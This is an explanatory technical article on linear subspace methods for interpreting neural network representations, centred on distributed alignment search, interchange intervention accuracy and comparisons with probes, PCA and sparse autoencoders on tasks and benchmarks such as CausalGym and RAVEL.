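# Linear subspace methods for interpreting neural network representations

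## What does it mean for a subspace to carry a variable?

Linear subspace methods are techniques for finding where, and in what form, a neural network holds a particular piece of information while it works on a task. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. A researcher first guesses what the network might compute during the task, such as whether to carry a one when adding two numbers. The method then searches the space of the network's internal numbers for a direction, or a small set of directions, whose value behaves as the carry would. The best-known method, distributed alignment search (DAS), appeared in 2023 and finds the directions by automatic optimisation.

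### States and directions

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called activations, one per neuron. A language model's input is a string of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a list for every token. A *state* is the vector of activations at one layer and one token position. States have 768 entries in BERT-base, an early language model, and thousands in current models. Nearly all language models use the transformer architecture, and in transformers researchers most often study the *residual stream*, a vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds its output to.

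If a network had only two neurons, each state would be a point on a sheet of graph paper, and the same geometry applies with 768 neurons. A *direction* is a vector d of length one. The coordinate of a state h along d is their dot product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. When d points along the first axis, this coordinate is the first neuron's activation, and when d tilts away from the axes, it is a weighted sum of several neurons' activations. A *subspace* is the set of all weighted sums of a few chosen directions, so one direction gives a line and two give a plane. We usually describe a subspace by an *orthonormal basis*, a set of directions at right angles to each other. *Projecting* a state onto the subspace means multiplying each basis direction by the state's coordinate along it and adding the results. This gives the part of the state that lies inside the subspace,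 and the remainder is at right angles to the subspace.

A single neuron sometimes holds a variable, but nothing in ordinary training favours this. A layer reads the residual stream through a weight matrix, which can pick out a direction that combines several neurons as easily as one aligned with a single neuron. A network can also store more features than it has neurons, in which case features have to share neurons. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that if a network stores features as directions and reads them back linearly, the number it can hold grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

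*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a two-neuron network in which the sharing is easy to see. The network computes the logical AND of two inputs, p and q, with true as 1 and false as 0. Its score is the sum of the two neurons' values minus 1.8, and it outputs "true" when the score is above zero.

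| p, q | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, false | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| false, true | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| true, false | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| true, true | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

Every state in the table equals p times (0.94, 0.34) plus q times (−0.34, 0.94), so each column mixes p and q. These two directions are the standard axes rotated by 20 degrees, and a state's coordinates along them are p and q.

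### The linear representation hypothesis

The tilted directions in the AND network exist because its designers put them there. The *linear representation hypothesis* is the empirical claim that trained networks also represent things as directions. Before the idea had this name, Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 that the difference between the word vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that a state is a sum of vectors, one for each concept it encodes.

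*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which networks represent all their features as linear directions, from a weak version that covers only some features. The strong version has known counterexamples. Some recurrent networks encode a token's position in a concentric pattern, and language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because finding a feature that isn't represented linearly doesn't contradict it.

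Researchers disagree about whether the circle is a counterexample, though the disagreement may be only about definitions. Lee and colleagues count it as one. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, answer that a linear feature can have more than one dimension. The days of the week need a plane, which is still a linear subspace. Their reading is more useful for subspace methods, because a method that can look for a line can usually look for a plane too. The concentric code is harder to count as linear in this way.

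Lee and colleagues argue that for a claim of linearity to have a definite meaning, researchers must specify the model, the place in the model, the variable and the data. To show why the variable matters, they cite a network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. Linear readouts of its states distinguished black pieces from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy. Readouts of whether a piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99 percent accuracy at the fourth layer. A failed search for a subspace may therefore only mean that the researcher chose the wrong variable.

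### Reading a variable and using it

"This subspace carries the variable" can mean that an outside observer can read the variable from it. Researchers test this with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained on the network's states to predict the variable. It can also mean that the network itself uses the subspace, so that changing a state's coordinates there changes the output in the way the variable would. The first can be true without the second. Suppose the AND network had a third neuron that copied p exactly but had a weight of zero in the output score. A probe could read p from that neuron without error, but changing the neuron would never change the network's answer.

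Real networks show the same gap. Barez and colleagues recount that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 found many kinds of information in network states, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. But a probe can establish only that information is present. As *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) states, decodability does not imply that the model relies on the feature. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a linear probe on a language model's final-layer state recovered the right answer 74 percent of the time on trials where the model had picked the wrong one from about 50 candidates, against a chance level of 2 percent.

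Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, measured the gap by intervention. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, an open model from Google, to answer factual questions falsely, and they used an existing probe for truth. With a sparse autoencoder (a second network that breaks a state into many components, few of them active at once), they listed the components that the probe weighted most. They also listed the components to which the model's own true-or-false answer was most sensitive. Deleting components on both lists flipped the answer on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many they deleted. Deleting components that ranked high for the probe alone flipped about 6 percent, and deleting random components flipped 1 percent. The contrast was weaker, 12 percent against 8.5 percent, when they chose the components on one half of the data and tested them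 on the other. The probe's components therefore had some effect on the answer, but their weight in the probe was a poor guide to which components affected it most.

Decodability and causal effect can each occur with little of the other. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both cases in vision transformers that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the states at the objects' positions flips the prediction, although probes recover little about the count there. In the final layer, probes decode the count accurately from the states at those positions, but replacing them no longer affects the prediction.

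Only an intervention can support a claim that the network uses a subspace. The simplest intervention deletes a direction and measures how much performance drops. A drop means that something in the network depended on the direction, but gives little indication of what. Swapping in the direction's value from another input is more informative, because it tests a prediction about which answer the network should then give.

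### Swapping one variable

The prediction comes from a *causal model*, a small hypothetical algorithm for the task with named intermediate variables. For the AND task, Geiger and colleagues use two such variables. V1 takes the value of p, V2 takes the value of q, and the output is true when both are true. An *interchange intervention* on V1 runs the algorithm on one input, the *base*, but sets V1 to the value it has on another input, the *source*. If the base is (false, true) and the source is (true, false), V1 becomes true and V2 stays true, so the output is true. Without the intervention, both inputs give false, so a network cannot match this prediction by repeating the answer to either of them.

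The same operation on a network is also called activation patching. The researcher runs the source input and records a state, then runs the base input and overwrites part of its state with the recorded values. If neuron 1 held V1, overwriting neuron 1 would be enough. This works for the pair above, where the neurons become 0.94 and 0.94, their sum is 1.88, and the network outputs "true". It fails when the source is (true, true). The neurons are then 0.60 and 0.94, and their sum of 1.54 is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false" where the causal model predicts "true".

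The remedy is to swap a coordinate along a tilted direction. For example, let the direction be d = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one, the base state be (2, 1), and the source state be (3, 4).

- The base coordinate along d is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.
- The source coordinate along d is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.
- The base state therefore has to move 3 units along d: (2, 1) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.8, 3.4).

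Patching changes the activations of both neurons, but it changes only the coordinate along d, which is now 5, as in the source. The coordinate along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) is still −1, as in the base state, since −0.8 × 3.8 + 0.6 × 3.4 = −1.

For a subspace of any dimension, put the directions of an orthonormal basis side by side as the columns of a matrix P. Multiplying a state by Pᵀ, the transpose of P, gives its coordinates in the subspace, and multiplying those by P turns them back into a vector, so P Pᵀ is the projection onto the subspace. The swap is then

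**patched state = base + P Pᵀ (source − base)**

Equivalently, the patched state is the base's part outside the subspace plus the source's part inside it. The notes *What is DAS doing?* illustrate this with four neurons and a variable that occupies the second and third. Patching a base state (a, b, c, d) with a source state (e, f, g, h) gives (a, f, g, d). If P has as many columns as the state has entries, the formula replaces the whole state. Every orthonormal basis of a given subspace yields the same P Pᵀ, so the researcher is testing the subspace rather than the particular directions that describe it. For causal models with several variables, *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets out the hypothesis that each variable has its own subspace, orthogonal to the others, and that the remainder has no effect on behaviour. A swap in one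 subspace then does not change the other variables.

One successful swap is weak evidence, so researchers run many and report *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of interchange interventions after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction. The AND task has four inputs and therefore sixteen pairs of base and source. Swapping neuron 1 matches the prediction for V1 on fifteen of them, an IIA of 94 percent, while swapping the coordinate along (0.94, 0.34) matches on all sixteen. An IIA is hard to interpret without the score of a trivial intervention for comparison. Here, leaving the network untouched would already match on twelve pairs, because the causal model predicts no change of answer for them.

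IIA extends ordinary accuracy. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) points out that when the base and source are the same input, IIA reduces to agreement between the network's outputs and the algorithm's. Using different inputs makes it a stricter test, which can distinguish algorithms with identical outputs. The tutorial *Distributed Alignment Search* (Laird, 2024) gives four causal models that all correctly decide whether a number lies between two bounds. One has a single intermediate variable, for the comparison with the lower bound, while another has a variable for each bound, and the two make different predictions after a swap.

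In the two-neuron network, the meaning of a successful swap is clear because we can read from the weights that p enters along one direction and that the output depends on it. We can't check this so easily in a language model. An optimiser searches a space with thousands of dimensions and selects a direction because swaps along it work. The patched state may also be one the network never reaches on an ordinary input. Even in the small calculation above, the first neuron ended at 3.8, higher than its value in either the base or the source. It is therefore unclear what we learn about the network when such a swap produces the answer the causal model predicts.

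## How does distributed alignment search find a subspace?

Before 2023, researchers who ran interchange interventions picked groups of neurons by hand and tested them one at a time. A state with 768 entries has far too many groups to test them all. Geiger and colleagues estimate that testing every set of 32 neurons would take about 2 × 10⁵⁸ seconds. Even that search would miss a variable that lies along a tilted direction, as p does in the AND network. DAS instead finds the subspace by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the numbers that define the subspace to lower an error score. On the network used for the estimate, a DAS run took 18 minutes.

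### The steps of the algorithm

*Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applies DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Each prompt in the task gives a price range and an amount, and Alpaca should answer "Yes" if the amount lies in the range and "No" otherwise. A DAS run on this task has seven steps.

1. The researcher writes a causal model. It might have one intermediate variable, which is true when the amount is above the lower bound. Its output is "Yes" when this variable is true and the amount is also below the upper bound.
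2. The researcher chooses a site, meaning a layer and a token position, and a number of dimensions, k.
3. A program samples pairs of base and source inputs and uses the causal model to compute the answer after a swap. Suppose the base asks whether 1.50 lies between 2.50 and 7.50, and the source asks whether 9.50 lies between 3.50 and 8.50. Both answers are "No". Moving the source's value of the variable into the base makes the variable true, and 1.50 is below 7.50, so the counterfactual answer is "Yes".
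4. The program runs the network on both inputs and multiplies each state at the site by a rotation matrix R. It replaces the first k coordinates of the rotated base state with those of the rotated source state, then multiplies by the inverse of R to return to the original axes.
5. The program finishes the base run from the patched state and compares the network's output with the counterfactual answer.
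6. Gradient descent changes R to make the counterfactual answer more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
7. After many rounds of steps 3 to 6, the researcher measures IIA on pairs that the program did not use for training.

The comparison in step 5 uses the *cross-entropy*:

**loss = average over pairs of −log p(counterfactual answer)**

Here p is the probability that the network gives to the counterfactual answer after the swap. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30.

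Distributed alignment search minimises cross-entropy instead of maximising IIA directly because IIA is a count and changes only in jumps. In the two-neuron AND network, R has a single adjustable number, the angle of the direction. Swapping along any direction tilted by between about 14 and 23 degrees gives an IIA of 100 percent for p, so a small turn within that range doesn't change the score. Cross-entropy changes smoothly with the angle, so gradient descent can use its slope to adjust the angle.

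The search needs many pairs but little computing power by the standards of language models. For a small network, Geiger and colleagues trained R on 640,000 pairs in under ten minutes on one graphics processor. For Alpaca, Wu and colleagues used 20,000 pairs and about an hour and a half per run. The result can depend on the starting value of R, because gradient descent may settle on a local optimum. Both groups therefore ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result.

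### Keeping the directions orthogonal

R must stay orthogonal during training, meaning that its rows have length one and are at right angles to each other. Without this constraint, the search could stretch values as well as swap them. If k is 1 and the length of the single direction in P grows from one to two, the formula base + P Pᵀ (source − base) moves the base state four times as far as it should. The search could then succeed by exaggerating the source's value instead of finding where the network holds the variable.

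An ordinary gradient step would generally leave the matrix no longer orthogonal. The usual solution, which both groups took from the software library PyTorch, is to store unconstrained numbers and compute an orthogonal matrix from them at every step. One way to do this uses the matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, for a matrix A whose transpose is −A. The matrix exp(A) is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, −t) and (t, 0), and exp(A) is the rotation by the angle t, whatever value gradient descent gives t.

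The full matrix contains more than DAS needs. Write the first k rows of R as Pᵀ and the remaining rows as Qᵀ. After the swap, rotating back gives

**patched state = P Pᵀ source + Q Qᵀ base**

Since R is orthogonal, P Pᵀ + Q Qᵀ is the identity matrix, so Q Qᵀ base equals base − P Pᵀ base. Substituting this gives the earlier swap formula, base + P Pᵀ (source − base), which doesn't contain Q. In the four-neuron example from *What is DAS doing?*, R moves the second and third neurons to the front, and the order of the other two makes no difference.

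Learning k orthonormal columns is therefore equivalent to learning the full rotation, but it requires learning far fewer numbers. For a two-dimensional subspace of a state with 512 entries, there are 1,024 instead of 262,144. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) learn only the k columns in *RAVEL*, a benchmark for methods of this kind.

A causal model with two variables needs two subspaces. DAS gives the first k rows of R to one variable and the next k rows to the other, so the subspaces are automatically orthogonal. Each variable can then take its value from a different source:

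**patched state = base + P₁ P₁ᵀ (source₁ − base) + P₂ P₂ᵀ (source₂ − base)**

During training, Geiger and colleagues randomly swapped either one variable or both. The method assumes that the subspaces are at right angles to each other. If a network encoded two variables along directions 60 degrees apart, no rotation could give each variable its own coordinate, but a more flexible alignment map could.

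### How many dimensions?

Gradient descent finds the best subspace of a given size, but the original method has no way to choose the size. The simplest solution is to train a separate subspace for each of several sizes and compare their scores on validation data. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions in states with 4,096 entries. For most of the attributes they studied, 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked best.

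A sweep that tries only a few sizes may miss the right one, and trying every size is impractical. *Boundless DAS*, which Wu and colleagues introduced for the Alpaca study, learns the size together with the rotation. A sharp boundary between swapped and unswapped coordinates would give gradient descent no slope to follow, since moving the boundary a little usually changes nothing. Boundless DAS therefore begins with a blurred boundary. For a variable whose coordinates run from position a to position b, the weight of coordinate i is

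**weight of i = σ((i − a)/β) × σ((b − i)/β)**

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each rotated coordinate becomes a mixture of its source value, in proportion to the weight, and its base value. The number β, called the temperature, sets the amount of blur.

Suppose a is 0 and b is 200. At a temperature of 50, coordinate 100 has a weight of 0.78, and coordinate 250, which is outside the boundary, has a weight of 0.27. Moving b slightly changes both weights and therefore the loss, so gradient descent can adjust b. Wu and colleagues lowered the temperature from 50 to 0.1 during training. At 0.1, the weights of coordinates 100 and 250 are practically 1 and 0. For the final test, they rounded every weight to 0 or 1, which makes the intervention an ordinary subspace swap.

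In a sample of 100 runs on Alpaca, the boundaries sometimes closed completely, which Wu and colleagues took to mean that the site had no significant causal role. When the boundaries stayed open, each variable occupied 5 to 10 percent of the state, or roughly 200 to 400 dimensions. That is a large space for a variable that is only true or false, which could in principle fit in one dimension.

### Requiring other attributes to stay the same

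The loss depends only on the outputs for which the researcher has supplied counterfactual answers. Suppose we want to find the subspace in which a language model represents a city's continent. We run the prompt "Paris is in the continent of", replace the subspace's value with the one from a sentence about Tokyo, and train the subspace until the model outputs "Asia". A subspace containing all the model's information about the city would also pass this test, because the swap would replace everything about Paris with the corresponding information about Tokyo.

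Huang and colleagues therefore score a subspace in two ways. The *Cause* score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value. The *Iso* score, for isolation, is the share of swaps after which the other attributes keep their values. With the continent swapped, a prompt about the language people speak in Paris should still produce "French". Their multi-task version of DAS trains on both requirements:

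**loss = loss on the target attribute + average loss on the other attributes**

For the other attributes, the correct answer after the swap is the base's own answer.

The researchers tested both versions on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta, using attributes of cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On cities left out of training, standard DAS averaged 73 percent on Cause and 51 percent on Iso, while the multi-task version averaged 57 and 90 percent. Across all five kinds of entity, the mean of the two scores was 56.5 percent for standard DAS and 60.1 percent for the multi-task version. A larger subspace generally raised the Cause score and lowered the Iso score, so the best k depends on how much isolation matters to the researcher.

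The extra term can also lead the search to a subspace that preserves the other attributes but has almost no effect on the target attribute. For the past tense of unseen verbs, standard DAS scored 92 percent on Cause and 12 percent on Iso, while the multi-task version scored 1 percent on Cause and 88 percent on Iso. Some pairs of attributes, such as a city's country and its language, remained entangled even with the extra term. The method may have failed in these cases, or the model may not represent the two attributes in separate subspaces.

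### The first experiments: equality and inference

Geiger and colleagues first tested DAS on a task from cognitive psychology. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z, and the answer is true if the objects match within both pairs, (w, x) and (y, z), or within neither. For example, the answer is true for A, A, B, B and for A, B, C, D, but false for A, B, C, C. The researchers represented each object as a random vector and trained a network with three hidden layers until it answered perfectly, including for vectors it had not seen in training.

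They compared three causal models that all solve the task. The first computes both equalities, w = x and y = z, and then checks whether the two agree. The second has a variable only for w = x, and the third has a variable only for the identity of w.

In the first layer of a network with 16 neurons per layer, the IIA for both equalities was 88 percent with one dimension per variable, 97 percent with two and 100 percent with eight. With eight dimensions each, the two variables take up the entire state, so the perfect score came from dividing it into two halves. The IIA for the identity of w stayed at about 50 percent, which is chance. In the second layer, the IIA for both equalities was only 51 to 57 percent, possibly because the network had already combined the equalities into its answer by then.

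For comparison, Geiger and colleagues searched over groups of adjacent neurons and reached 60 percent in the first layer. They also replaced the learned rotation with a nearby one that only reorders neurons and flips their signs, which reached 73 percent. The learned rotation's result therefore depended on directions that combine several neurons.

As a further control, Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on networks with random weights, which perform at chance on the task. In small networks, the search could not raise IIA, and they read this as a sign that DAS cannot build new behaviour out of random structure. That holds only for the smaller networks, because IIA did rise when they made the hidden layer orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input. A very wide layer contains so many directions that some have the desired effect by accident.

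The other experiment used natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence entails another, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. The sentences in each pair differ by one word. "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" entails the same sentence with "car" in place of "taxi", because every taxi is a car. Negation reverses the relation, so "not playing sitars" does not entail "not playing instruments". The causal model has one variable for whether there is a negation and another for whether the word in the first sentence entails the word that replaces it in the second.

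Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base until it solved the task, then searched the states of the token BERT uses for classification. In the ninth of twelve layers, IIA was 96 percent with 64 dimensions per variable and 100 percent with 256. The rotation that only reorders neurons and flips signs scored 51 percent. Their paper gives identical neuron-search scores for both experiments, probably because of a copying error, so they are not a reliable comparison here. The IIA figures in both experiments are for the pairs used in training.

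They then kept the first rotation fixed and trained a second one to look for a smaller subspace within each subspace they had found. In the equality network, they found no part of the subspace for w = x that behaved like the identity of w, since the IIA stayed at about 50 percent. In BERT, half of the subspace for "the first word entails the second" behaved like the identity of a single word, with an IIA of 97 to 98 percent. They concluded that the whole subspace encodes the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. Swapping it had still matched the predictions for the relation perfectly, because replacing the base's words with the source's also replaces the relation between them.

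### Price comparison in Alpaca

The networks above either had only small layers or had been trained for the task. Wu and colleagues asked whether the method would work on a general language model not trained for the task. Their model, Alpaca, answered 85 percent of the price prompts correctly. They kept the price ranges between 2.50 and 7.50 dollars wide because Alpaca made more errors on narrower or wider ones.

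They ran Boundless DAS in seven of Alpaca's 32 layers, at every token position from the first digit of the amount to the end of the prompt. The table gives the highest IIA for each of four causal models, and the approximate IIA when they used a random rotation instead of a learned one.

| Causal model's intermediate variables | Highest IIA | Random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Is the amount above the lower bound? | 0.90 | 0.50 |
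| Is it above the lower bound? Is it below the upper bound? | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| The range itself | 0.72 | 0.60 |

The two models that include the bounds checks scored 0.40 and 0.36 higher than with a random rotation, while the other two scored only 0.10 and 0.12 higher. The best score is higher than Alpaca's own accuracy, which can happen when a swap puts the network in a state that leads to a correct answer. Scores for the checks were high around the tenth layer, just after the amount, and later at the last token of the prompt, but much lower at several tokens in between. Wu and colleagues infer that Alpaca finishes the comparisons near the amount and later copies the results to the position where it produces its answer.

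They also tested whether the subspaces still worked when the prompts changed. A subspace trained with the range 5.49 to 8.49 scored 0.94, and 0.95 when they changed the range to 2.51 to 5.51. The highest IIA was 0.83 when they added irrelevant sentences to the start of the prompt, such as "Koalas start each day with a long nap". It was also 0.83 when they changed the required answers to "True" and "False", although scores fell near the output, where the choice of answer word matters. On 1,000 prompts that Alpaca answered wrongly, the two-variable model still reached 0.71, which is some evidence that Alpaca makes the same comparisons when it gets the answer wrong.

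In their most informative control, Wu and colleagues used a LLaMA network of the same size with random weights. Its accuracy on the task was close to zero because it had not been trained to produce "Yes" or "No". When they ran Boundless DAS on its first layer, the IIA was as high as 69 percent, depending on the token, but always giving the most common answer would score 66 percent. The search had found directions that made the network produce the answer words but did not distinguish between them. It could just as well find directions that made the network produce "dog" and "give". The IIA fell to zero both on the changed prompts and when they moved the subspace to another random network.

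Without these controls, an IIA of 69 percent would look respectable, even though it came from a random network that can't do the task. Because the search can score this high when there is nothing to find, the transfer tests matter more than the random rotation, which only measures what a subspace achieves without any search. Alpaca's subspaces passed the transfer tests and the random network's did not, which is good evidence that the search found something Alpaca had learned.

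### What a high IIA establishes

An IIA of 100 percent means that every tested swap worked as predicted. Wu and colleagues argue that such a score identifies a correct causal structure in the network, though perhaps not the only one. In the BERT experiment, for example, the subspace had a perfect score for the relation between two words, but a closer look showed that it encoded the words themselves. A low score is even less conclusive. The researcher may have tested the wrong variable, as in the Othello example, or the network may represent the variable in a form that no linear subspace captures.

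An IIA below 100 percent measures how well the causal model approximates the network. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues define such approximations by three things the researcher must specify: how to compare two outcomes, how often each intervention occurs, and how to summarise the comparisons in one number. IIA counts two outcomes as either the same or different and averages over the sampled pairs, so a different sample can give a different score for the same subspace. In the AND network, the IIA for swapping neuron 1 drops from 94 to 75 percent if we keep only the four pairs for which the causal model predicts a change of answer.

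The experimenter also chooses the site and k, the dimension of the subspace. In the equality network, IIA fell from 100 percent in the first layer to near chance in the second, and within the first layer it varied between 88 and 100 percent depending on k. Reporting the highest IIA over many sites and three starting points, as in the Alpaca study, favours lucky results, so running the same search on a random network is a fairer comparison than using a single random rotation.

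Researchers also choose the loss, and the subspace that minimises it may not have the highest IIA. Suppose we convert the AND network's score into a probability of "true" with the function σ and compute the cross-entropy for p over all sixteen pairs. The loss is lowest for a direction tilted by about 10 degrees, where IIA is 94 percent. The direction along which p enters the network, at 20 degrees, has an IIA of 100 percent but a slightly higher loss. Moving from 20 to 10 degrees makes one pair wrong, but it raises the probability of the correct output on some other pairs enough to lower the loss overall.

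## How do other linear methods choose their directions, and which do best?

DAS needs a causal model to supply the counterfactual answers it trains on. Other methods need only class labels, such as whether p is true for each input, and some need only the network's states. Researchers can compare these methods with DAS by using the same kind of swap to test the directions they produce.

### Directions from class labels

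*Difference of means*, the simplest method, averages the states in each class and uses the difference between the two averages as the direction. In the AND network, the average state is (0.77, 0.81) when p is true and (−0.17, 0.47) when p is false. The difference is (0.94, 0.34), which is exactly the direction along which p enters the network.

The method works here because q is true equally often in both classes. If we leave out the input (true, false), q is always true when p is true, and the difference becomes (0.77, 0.81). This direction is tilted by more than 45 degrees instead of 20, because it now mixes p with q. *Linear discriminant analysis* is meant to correct such errors by multiplying the difference by the inverse of the covariance within each class. This gives less weight to directions in which states of the same class vary widely, such as q's direction in the example.

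A linear probe also needs class labels, and its learned weight vector serves as the direction. To find a subspace instead of a single direction, Huang and colleagues used an adversarial probe, which searches for the k directions whose removal makes the best remaining linear classifier as inaccurate as possible. All these methods favour directions from which an observer can read the variable, whether or not the network uses them.

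### Directions from states alone

*Principal component analysis* (PCA) picks the direction along which the states vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. In the AND network, the four states are the corners of a square, so they vary equally in every direction and PCA doesn't favor p's direction over any other. *K-means* clustering sorts the states into two groups by distance and uses the difference between the groups' averages as the direction.

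In a sparse autoencoder, each component, or *feature*, has its own direction. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the states and penalises the use of many features at once. Huang and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features on states with 4,096 entries. This autoencoder loses some information when it converts a state to features and back, whereas a rotation loses none.

PCA and sparse autoencoders produce many directions but don't show which ones carry the variable. Choosing among them still requires labels or a causal model.

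In *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, Huang and Hahn (2026) try to find whole variables without labels. They start from the fact that values of one variable exclude each other (the previous token cannot be both "the" and "a"), while values of different variables can occur together. Suppose a state has three coordinates. One variable has three values, represented by three directions in the plane of the first two coordinates, and a second variable uses the third coordinate. In the plane of the first two, all states lie on three lines, so each state has close neighbours. In the plane of the first and third coordinates, the states spread out and their neighbours are farther away.

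*Neighbour distance minimisation* learns a rotation that divides the representation space into subspaces in which each state is as close as possible to its nearest neighbour. It starts with small subspaces of equal size. When two of them have high mutual information, meaning that the coordinates in one help to predict those in the other, it merges them and continues training. The final subspaces are as independent of each other as the method can make them.

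Huang and Hahn tested the subspaces on GPT-2 Small, an early language model in which other researchers had already traced the variables for two tasks. They replaced the values in one subspace at a time with values from an input that differed in a single variable. If the subspaces match the variables, one subspace should account for most of the effect. They measured how concentrated the effect was with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all subspaces have the same effect and close to 1 when one has nearly all of it.

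The average was 0.71, compared with 0.56 for clusters of sparse-autoencoder features, 0.38 for the better of two PCA versions and 0.21 for a random rotation. The researchers count anything above 0.6 as satisfactory, but the 0.71 comes from the training settings that did best on these same tests. Before adjusting for subspace size, the sparse-autoencoder clusters also concentrated the effect more in two of the five tests.

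Huang and Hahn also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, using prompts that falsely stated that Max Planck had won the Nobel Prize in Literature. When asked for the field of his prize, the model repeated the prompt's answer about 60 percent of the time. Replacing the activations in one 256-dimensional subspace with those from a prompt about an invented person raised this to 100 percent, apparently by removing the model's stored information about Planck. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only the copying from the prompt. The method's smallest subspaces have 32 dimensions, which is large for a variable with few values, and Huang and Hahn could not interpret some of the smaller subspaces.

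The methods above use the same directions for every state. Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, instead divide the space into as many as 32,000 regions, each with its own ten-dimensional subspace:

**state ≈ centre of the region + offset within the region's subspace**

This is a *mixture of factor analysers*, a statistical model from the 1990s. Gradient descent fits the centres and subspaces together by maximising the probability of 100 million sampled states under the model. One region in Llama-3.1-8B covered film and fiction genres, and its directions distinguished fantasy from detective stories and television series. The method is linear only within each region, because the region a state belongs to is not a linear function of the state.

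### Masks trained with a causal model

A *mask* needs the same causal model as DAS, but it selects from existing coordinates instead of learning new directions. The coordinates can be neurons, principal components or sparse-autoencoder features. Each coordinate i has an adjustable number mᵢ, and during training the patched value is

**patchedᵢ = (1 − σ(mᵢ/T)) × baseᵢ + σ(mᵢ/T) × sourceᵢ**

The temperature T falls during training, as in Boundless DAS. A penalty in the loss keeps the number of swapped coordinates small. In the AND network, the best mask over neurons selects neuron 1 and reaches an IIA of only 94 percent, because no set of whole neurons can reproduce a tilted direction.

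### Which directions change the output most?

In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven ways of choosing a single direction on 29 grammatical tasks. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, with 400 training examples per task. In one task, the base begins "The author near the senators" and the source begins "The authors near the senators", so the swap should change the next word from "is" to "are".

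Their measure of effect is a log odds-ratio:

**effect = log(p(is)/p(are)) before the swap + log(p(are)/p(is)) after it**

A swap has an effect of 0 if it changes nothing, and 4.4 if it reverses probabilities of 0.9 for "is" and 0.1 for "are". For each layer, Arora and colleagues took the largest effect across token positions, then averaged these effects over layers. The table gives the results for the largest model they tested, with 6.9 billion parameters.

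| Method | What it needs | Effect | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | Counterfactual answers | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | Class labels | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | Class labels | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| K-means | States only | 1.87 | 1.54 |
| PCA | States only | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | Class labels | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Random direction | Nothing | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS had by far the largest effect, though researchers have since re-examined how to interpret effects this large. Linear discriminant analysis did badly even though it uses labels, possibly because 400 examples are too few to estimate the covariance of states with thousands of entries.

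The last column adjusts for a control task in which each method had to produce an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs. DAS was good at this too, so the adjustment removed most of its lead. Its selectivity was slightly higher than the probe's in the three smallest models, but lower in all six models with at least 160 million parameters. A large part of its advantage therefore came from its ability to force outputs unrelated to grammar. The probe had a smaller effect, but a larger share of it was specific to the task.

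### Which methods separate one variable from another?

In CausalGym, only one feature of the sentence changes, so a direction can score well even if it carries other information. The RAVEL benchmark also requires other attributes to keep their values after the swap. Huang and colleagues compared eight interventions on Llama2-7B. The scores below are averages of Cause and Iso, in percent, for entities or prompt templates left out of training.

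| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| PCA | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Adversarial probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Mask over neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| Multi-task mask | 53.7 | 53.9 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The methods trained on counterfactual answers generally did best, and PCA did no better than replacing the whole state. The scores for PCA and the sparse autoencoder are not wholly unsupervised, because a classifier trained on the attribute's labels chose their features. DAS could not separate a city's country from its language. All five supervised methods had difficulty with the same pairs of attributes, despite their different training objectives, which suggests that the problem lies in the model itself rather than in DAS. However, all five look for linear features, so a non-linear method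 might still separate these attributes.

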